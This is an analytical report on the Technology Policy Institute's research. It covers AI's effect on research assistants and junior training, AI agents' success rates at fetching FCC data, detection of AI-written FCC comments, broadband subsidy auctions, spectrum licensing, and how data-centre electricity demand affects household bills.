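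Another possibility is that the data come too early. Papers appear long after the research, and AI tools that could complete a multi-step analysis with little supervision arrived only in 2025. Wallsten adds that businesses took years to reorganise around mainframe computers, and economists may be as slow to learn how to supervise a model. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test for now, because a nearly flat line is consistent with both slow replacement and none. Wallsten claims only that credits have not fallen sharply, and the evidence supports that.

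### What AI did in TPI's own research

Wallsten has moved faster than the economists he counted, although as recently as November 2025 he had good reason not to. In *From Simple to Impossible*, Lovin and Wallsten (2025) asked six AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to fetch broadband data from the FCC's website, running each task 25 times per model. When given exact instructions to download one file on fibre connections in Iowa, the agents succeeded 52% of the time on average. The most common mistake was to download the same file repeatedly without detecting that the download had already succeeded.

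No agent ever managed to download every available release of the data or to work out how many places had gained fibre each year. Lovin and Wallsten called this a "capability cliff", but it came partly from the test's design. The agents worked by looking at screenshots and clicking, Google's tool could only browse the web and so could not have done the analysis, and the instruction to download "all" the data was ambiguous, as Lovin and Wallsten partly concede. None of the agents tried writing a script to process the files.

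In *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI*, Wallsten (2026) describes how he completed a study of six broadband subsidy programs in two weeks without a research assistant. It would once have taken him a year. Claude assembled the data, wrote and ran the code, estimated the regressions, made the tables and drafted text. OpenAI's Codex then wrote separate code to re-estimate the results. Of the 563 numbers in the tables, 561 matched, and the other two differed because of rounding errors.

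That is impressive, but it mainly tests whether the code carried out the plan. Codex started from the data Claude had assembled, although it checked substantial parts of how Claude built them. If the plan compared funded places with the wrong unfunded ones, both systems could produce the same misleading number. Wallsten chose the questions and comparison groups himself and reviewed the results at each step, but he read only some of the code.

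His clearest example of an error that needed a person to catch it comes from 2024. Claude had cleaned some data for him and the results looked wrong, so he asked whether it had removed stray spaces at the beginning and end of the entries. It had not, and when it reran the analysis the problem disappeared. Newer models may well avoid this mistake. He attributes his suspicion that something was wrong to decades of making similar errors.

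Outside evidence also suggests that agents are good at carrying out a known analysis. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the original margin of error over 70% of the time. An economist would not accept an assistant who got the sign wrong in one case out of seven, but those results date from April, and models have improved considerably since.

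### The loss of training

In *Preserving the Bottom Rung*, published by the Technology Policy Institute in May 2025, Wallsten warns that if AI takes over the work of junior researchers, they may lose the experience they need to become senior ones. Cleaning data is tedious, he argues, but it taught him and his former assistants to recognise a bad result, and using AI still requires that skill. He no longer hires assistants, which saves his small think tank money now but contributes to a later shortage of experts that will affect everyone.

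This is a market failure in the sense of TPI's founding principle. Luis Rayo, an economist quoted by Kellogg Insight (2026), explains that the market used to supply the training anyway because apprentices paid for it by working for less than the value of what they produced. Once AI does that work more cheaply, beginners have little to offer in exchange for training.

Wallsten (2026) returned to the subject in October with *AI Can Produce Research. Who Will Produce Researchers?*, which begins, "I'm helping destroy the ladder I once climbed." The AI assistants on his broadband study cost a few hundred dollars, and he points out that they will never get doctorates. He warns against concluding that society can now spend less on training researchers, because directing a model takes years of experience that a subscription does not provide. He thinks AI could improve apprenticeships as well as eliminate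 them.

He tentatively suggests teaching more logic and critical thinking, redesigning junior jobs around AI, and creating new apprenticeships in questioning answers, but admits that he doesn't know what these would look like. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* is more specific, proposing structured training of the kind hospitals give new doctors. Paying for this training would be difficult. American hospitals receive federal money for residencies, but a firm that trains a junior analyst at its own expense may lose her to a competitor.

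Wallsten rejects slowing the adoption of AI, but others who start from a similar argument are less sure that the market has the pace right. In the economic model in *The AI Skill Trap*, workers build skill by doing tasks themselves, and heavy use of AI gradually degrades the quality of data. The price of AI doesn't reflect this harm, so people use more of it than is best for society. Economists would normally propose taxing AI use or subsidizing the alternative. Wallsten's cost-benefit reasoning seems to point towards the subsidy, although he has not estimated how large it should be.

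All of this assumes that beginners are losing their jobs to AI, and the evidence is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and sees some evidence that AI has reduced demand for young white-collar workers. The best counter-evidence comes from Iscenko and Millet in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies. They find that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. That timing fits rising interest rates better than it fits AI.

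Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the finding, also reported by Kellogg Insight, that hiring in occupations exposed to AI has fallen for beginners but not for experienced workers. They could still be a cause, because employers often cut junior hiring first when money is tight.

Wallsten's own count of acknowledgments is also evidence against this, since more than a third of NBER papers still credit an assistant. But the count doesn't measure what those assistants learn. Someone who spends a year supervising Claude may be thanked in the same words as someone who spends it cleaning data, and may or may not learn to spot a bad result.

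### AI-written comments to the FCC

Federal agencies must consider public comments before they make most rules, and AI makes it easy to produce thousands of them. *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a February 2026 Technology Policy Institute paper by Wallsten and Lovin, examined whether this was happening at the FCC. Lovin downloaded all 144 comments from two proceedings, one on replacing old telephone networks and one on satellite rules, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector.

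Pangram splits a document into overlapping passages and scores each from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). It classified 131 comments, or 91%, as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 showed some trace of AI. It flagged 4.6% of the passages in the telephone proceeding and 1.2% in the satellite one.

A filing by the satellite company Embratel TVSAT was among those with intermediate scores on the AI detector. Its opening sections, on the company and foreign ownership, scored close to zero, while several later sections on technical rules scored above 0.5. The post's interpretation is that lawyers wrote the important parts and used AI for the routine ones. That may be right, but a detector might also mistake routine legal prose written by people for AI writing.

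The post acknowledges that detectors make mistakes, but gives no error rate for Pangram. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% of human comments, it would flag one or two of these 144, about as many as it classified as fully AI-generated. If it missed half of the AI-written ones, the true number would be around four. There could be a flood of AI-written comments only if Pangram missed nearly all of them, which is conceivable if filers edit the text to disguise it.

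The choice of proceedings is a bigger limitation. Both drew comments mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which have lawyers and file under their own names. Anyone using AI to fake public support would choose a controversy like net neutrality, on which the FCC received millions of comments. Wallsten and Lovin did not test a proceeding of that kind.

Claude wrote the post from Wallsten's prompts, as disclosed in a note at the top. The post contains a small mistake of the kind he worries nobody will be trained to notice. According to the text, the Embratel sections on reporting satellites' positions consistently scored above 50%, but the chart below it shows 42% for one of them.

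## Broadband, spectrum and electricity for AI

TPI's scholars developed their main argument about broadband subsidies without reference to AI, but the institute's recent work on electricity is mostly about data centres.

### Broadband subsidies and low bids

Customers' bills seldom cover the cost of a network that reaches only a few scattered homes, so governments subsidise it. They can choose the provider through an auction in which firms bid the subsidy they would need and the lowest qualified bid wins. If three firms offer to connect a county for $6 million, $8 million and $9 million, but the lowest bidder can't show that it can build the network, the government disqualifies it and pays the second firm $8 million.

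In *How not to waste $45 billion in broadband subsidies*, Wallsten and the Stanford economist Gregory Rosston favour auctions over grants that officials award at their discretion. Some winners of an earlier federal auction, the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, failed to deliver, but Rosston and Wallsten blame the procurement rules, not the bidding. (Rosston had advised a bidder.)

In *BEAD's Bidding for Broadband*, an August 2025 post for the Technology Policy Institute, Rosston and Wallsten discuss a problem that no auction fully solves, which is that the winning bidder can later ask for better terms. Congress set aside more than $42 billion in 2021 for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which funds states to extend high-speed internet. Rosston and Wallsten draw on a 1976 paper about bidding for city cable television franchises by Oliver Williamson, who later won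 a Nobel prize. Williamson pointed out that the winner becomes a monopolist, and that once the public depends on its network, the government can't credibly promise to refuse its requests.

A low bid therefore does not guarantee a low final cost. If a firm that needs $10 million bids $7 million and later obtains another $4 million, taxpayers pay $11 million, more than if an honest rival had won with a bid of $10 million. Firms have an incentive to bid this way, and Rosston and Wallsten quote a former head of Washington state's broadband office who wrote that some BEAD applicants were counting on continuing money from the Universal Service Fund, a federal telecoms subsidy. Satellite internet gives winners another excuse to ask for more money, because they can claim that they expected a monopoly when they bid low and then had to compete with Starlink.

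Rosston and Wallsten concede that nobody has a complete remedy. They would keep the cap of $4.5 billion a year on the part of the Universal Service Fund that supports expensive networks, so money for new networks would have to come from old ones. They also want the FCC to promise not to create a "BEAD Sustainability Fund", though they doubt bidders would believe it, since the FCC has repeatedly found money for new programs. In the long run they rely on competition, which makes any one provider easier to refuse. The share of rural people with at least two ground-based providers rose from 22% to 44% between June 2022 and December 2024. They think vouchers for customers would work better than paying companies to build, but are unlikely to be adopted.

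In June 2025 the federal agency in charge of BEAD removed a vague requirement for "middle class affordability", which Rosston and Wallsten thought would have given winning providers grounds to ask for more money. As of August 2025 states were selecting providers under the new rules. They had less reason to economise because they could not keep any money left over. Rosston and Wallsten fear renegotiation later, once the networks are running.

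Telecoms executives at the 2026 Aspen Forum connected broadband to AI. Lumen, a network operator, expects to expand from about 17 million miles of fibre at the end of 2025 to 58 million at the end of 2031 but may not get permits fast enough, according to the IEEE Techblog's *2026 TPI Aspen Forum* (2026). An AT&T executive said one large data centre might use as much fibre as the company lays in a year. Internet providers complained that the AI build-out was delaying their permits and raising their costs, including the price of memory for home equipment.

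### Spectrum licences and sharing

An exclusive licence lets one company use a band of frequencies in an area and keep others out. This protects the company's investment from interference, but the band may sit idle wherever the company has no use for it. Under sharing, several users take turns or accept limits on their transmitting power. More of the band gets used, but each user is less certain about what it can do. Mobile carriers generally prefer exclusive licences, while cable companies generally prefer sharing. TPI has taken money from both industries.

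The Technology Policy Institute's 2025 winter seminars covered the economics of allocating spectrum and the choice between licensing and sharing it. The institute held four more seminars in 2026, including sessions on satellites that connect directly to phones and on CBRS, a band that the US Navy shares with commercial users. The panels included outside experts as well as its own scholars, and the institute published takeaways from individual sessions rather than a joint recommendation for one system.

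### How ratepayers come to pay

A utility with a local monopoly can't set its own prices. State regulators decide how much it may collect, as Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, explain:

allowed revenue = (value of plants and wires × allowed rate of return) + operating costs

Plants and wires lose value as they age, and operating costs include fuel, maintenance and taxes. Regulators divide the total cost among ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay for electricity.

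Suppose a data centre reserves 500 megawatts (MW) and the utility spends $1 billion on a plant and lines to supply it. Regulators let the utility collect $100 million a year in return, of which $70 million is a 7% return on the investment and $30 million is for depreciation. If the data centre pays in proportion to its use and uses all 500 MW, it covers the whole sum. If it uses only 300 MW, it pays $60 million, and the utility will ask to collect the other $40 million from everyone else, which is $40 a year each if spread over a million households.

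A "take-or-pay" contract reduces the risk by making the customer pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. With a minimum of 80%, the data centre in the illustration would pay $80 million and the shortfall would halve. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) recommends such terms along with advance deposits. It cites Washington state's public power system, which built for demand that never came and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983. Bondholders bore much of that loss. A London Economics International report (2025) for an environmental law group says other ratepayers would probably bear such a loss if the utility owned its power plants.

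Utilities also have a reason to build too much, because they earn a larger return when they own more plants and wires. In the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *How Utilities are Forcing Ratepayers to Fund Discounted Rates for Data Centers*, Ari Peskoe argues that this leads them to offer technology companies attractive rates at other customers' expense.

### Incomplete restructuring

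Many American states broke up their electricity monopolies from the 1990s onwards, so that power plants compete in a wholesale market while the local wires remain a regulated monopoly. Other states kept utilities that own both the plants and the wires. In October 2025 TPI announced a talk by Frank Wolak, a Stanford economist, under the headline *AI's Energy Crisis Is Not What You Think*. According to TPI's *How Incomplete Electricity Industry Restructuring Threatens the AI Revolution*, Wolak argues that the obstacle for AI is the design of wholesale and retail markets more than demand or supply.

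The rulebook dates from a time when operators could turn gas and coal plants up or down as needed. It works badly when more power depends on wind and sun, and state and federal rules often conflict. Wolak thinks renewables exposed these faults but did not cause them. He also thinks data centres could make the grid more stable, which is plausible if they can cut their use when power is short.

AEI's *Big Tech's data centers won't get far* gives some reasons for caution. In two large regional markets, fossil fuel plants are closing faster than new generation opens, and most retail customers have not seen the promised savings from competition. Competitive markets have also never faced rapid growth in demand, whereas the old integrated utilities increased production by nearly 95% in the 25 years before the break-up began. Wolak could answer that these markets are only partly reformed, so they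 are a poor test of full reform. But the fully reformed American market he has in mind doesn't exist, which makes his claim hard to check.

Wolak's argument about the size of the problem is stronger. At the 2025 Aspen Forum he said that AI demand was not fundamentally new, since American electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1900 to 1970. The lawyer Marty Hopkins disagreed and cited Texas, where peak demand was 85.5 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 and forecasters expected 145 GW by 2031, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Debate Whether AI Energy Demand Is a New Crisis* (2025). That is growth of 6.8% a year, almost the same as the historical rate Wolak cited. The sudden change may be harder to handle than the growth rate itself, because national demand had grown by only 0.5% a year over the previous two decades and utilities had got used to building little.

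### The 3 percent scenario

In autumn 2026, Shane Greenstein, a Harvard Business School professor, noticed people online repeating the claim that investment in building data centres would take more than 3% of US GDP. He traced the figure to a working paper by the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh in a post for TPI, *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (Greenstein 2026). An earlier draft, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), gave different totals.

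| | September draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| US capacity completed by 2032 | 183 GW | 188 GW |
| Investment, 2025–2032 | $10.3 trillion | Nearly $9 trillion |
| Average share of GDP | 3.6% | 3.2% |

In the draft, a 1 GW campus cost about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. The draft's total also included early spending on another 118 GW due to open after 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh mainly wanted to know how companies could finance a boom of this size. He built the scenario from a consulting firm's records of thousands of planned and actual projects.

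Greenstein objects that a scenario shows what follows from a set of assumptions, while a forecast estimates what is likely after accounting for prices, shortages, politics and competitors' reactions. Officials who approve power lines and tax breaks need a forecast. He thinks nearly 3% of GDP is unlikely but finds half of the 3.2% plausible, and he points out that the headline number changed by over $1 trillion between drafts.

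The distinction is sound, but his doubts about the number are less well supported. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reported that BloombergNEF, a research firm, started from chips instead of project lists and expected American data centre demand of about 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033. That is close to the pace in Van Nieuwerburgh's draft, which also projected that five technology companies would spend over $800 billion in 2026, about 2.5% of a $32 trillion economy. Some of that money goes abroad or into other things, but Greenstein's 1.6% may still prove low for the next few years, even if the average through 2032 stays under 3%.

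*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives a lower estimate, based on a model of equipment shipments and cooling. They expect data centres to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. That is an average of 74 GW. It isn't directly comparable with BloombergNEF's 118 GW, because data centres don't run at full power all the time, but a utility that built for the higher number could end up with a good deal of idle capacity.

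### Who pays for AI's power

Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at Berkeley, told the Aspen Forum in August 2026 that the demand data centres have asked utilities to supply was "unprecedented", greater even than the demand created by the spread of air conditioning in the 1950s. He added that "everyone understands that's not a real number", because companies don't intend to build all the data centres for which they have requested power. *Data Center Demand Booming, but Supply Is Facing Constraints* (Daneman, 2026) reports that Marsden Hanna, Google's head of energy policy, said some developers file several identical requests to see which one a utility approves first. Borenstein still thought there was too little capacity for what should come online within three years.

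Greenstein told the Forum that companies used to put data centres near their customers and now look for land near power supplies. Prineville, Oregon, a town of about 10,000 people, has roughly 180 MW of Meta's data centre capacity. The Technology Policy Institute's *Video Now Available* reports his estimates for a typical 150 MW centre: $2 billion to $4 billion for the building, $5 billion to $15 billion for hardware and about $500 million a year to run it. The building and hardware therefore cost at least $47 billion per gigawatt, more than Van Nieuwerburgh assumed, so Greenstein's doubts about the 3% scenario must concern how much capacity companies will build.

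He had these doubts partly because chips, gas generators and electricians are scarce, and suppliers serve existing customers first, which favours large incumbents. Spending is also well ahead of revenue, and he thought developers had yet to build most of the applications that would justify it. He also said data centre construction accounted for roughly half of American GDP growth in the previous year. A slump in construction would therefore hurt the wider economy as well as the technology companies.

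Borenstein criticised the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data centres are supposed to cover all the costs they impose. TIME's *The Fraught Politics of Powering AI* reports that the pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. Borenstein's objection is that households will pay more even if data centres pay their own bills in full, because the most expensive plant needed in a wholesale market sets the price for every buyer. If that plant bids $40 per megawatt-hour and a new data centre brings in another that bids $50, everyone pays $50.

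He developed the point in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026), on the Energy Institute Blog. Governments don't normally make new buyers compensate old ones for higher prices. Nobody seriously asks natural gas export terminals to reimburse American gas users, for example. Such a price rise moves money from buyers to sellers, and it would not count as a market failure under TPI's founding principle. The idle plant in the earlier illustration comes closer to being a market failure, since the data centre causes a cost that it doesn't bear.

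Borenstein still wants to protect existing customers, given how fast demand is growing. One proposal would require data centres to bring new generating capacity. This at least addresses the shortage, though he warns that it is complicated too, because extra demand barely raises prices in most hours. Charging for new wires is also complicated, because a substation built for one data centre may later serve its neighbours, and spare capacity on an existing line has a cost if somebody else will soon need it.

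Wallsten moderated the panel on who pays. The Technology Policy Institute's *TPI Aspen Forum 2026* (2026) lists the speakers as Hanna, Georgia state senator Chuck Hufstetler and Debra Raggio of the developer PowerBridge. None was from a consumer group. Hanna said that Google's priority was to get capacity running quickly. At the previous year's Forum, he said that Google would pay its "fair share" through long-term contracts but cautioned against tariffs that single out one industry. Those positions are compatible if the contracts cover idle capacity, although outsiders could inspect special tariffs more easily.

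Hufstetler, a Republican, was "all for" more data centres in Georgia if they covered their own costs. His bill to shield other ratepayers had stalled, and he called data centres "politically toxic right now" because the public can't see their deals with utilities. HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks* reports that a US House committee also backed the idea of charging data centres for their own costs, voting 52–0 for a bill that would require state regulators to consider ways of doing so. The bill would leave the decision to the states.

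### Have data centres raised household bills?

*Gridlocked* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, argues that American households are "footing the bill" as utilities build for AI, and notes that retail energy bills have risen nearly 40% since 2020. The timing gives this claim some support, because average residential electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then rose more than twice as fast in 2025.

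Rivera Rivota and colleagues, however, attribute most of the increase up to 2025 to other causes, a mixture of storm repairs, wildfire prevention, ageing wires and fuel prices that differs by region. Wildfire costs alone add roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, while inflation-adjusted prices fell in 23 states between 2019 and 2025. Participants at expert roundtables organised by the same Columbia University centre concluded that large users had not been a principal driver of price rises so far and had lowered prices in some places (Rivera Rivota, Arent and colleagues, 2026, *Drivers of Electricity Prices and Load Growth in the United States*). Google's philanthropic arm helped to fund the research, so it is worth checking against other work.

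Long Lam and Natalie Northrup of the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that a large new user can cut other customers' rates by up to 6% or raise them by up to 9%. The outcome depends mostly on factors that regulators control, they told Roberts (2026), in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. Rates can fall because the new user helps pay for existing wires. HEC Paris describes a working paper by Olivier Darmouni and colleagues, which finds that the national effect on prices may stay modest while a few exposed regions face much larger costs. The mid-Atlantic states are probably among them, since Borenstein says that data centre demand has already raised wholesale prices there.

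These findings make it unlikely that AI explains most of the national rise, but they don't rule out an effect where data centres cluster. The effect may also be delayed. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) compared areas with different exposure to data centre growth and found that local electricity prices rose, but only some time after employment did. Utilities usually spend money before regulators let them recover it, so household bills through 2025 would not yet include much of the cost of the current boom.
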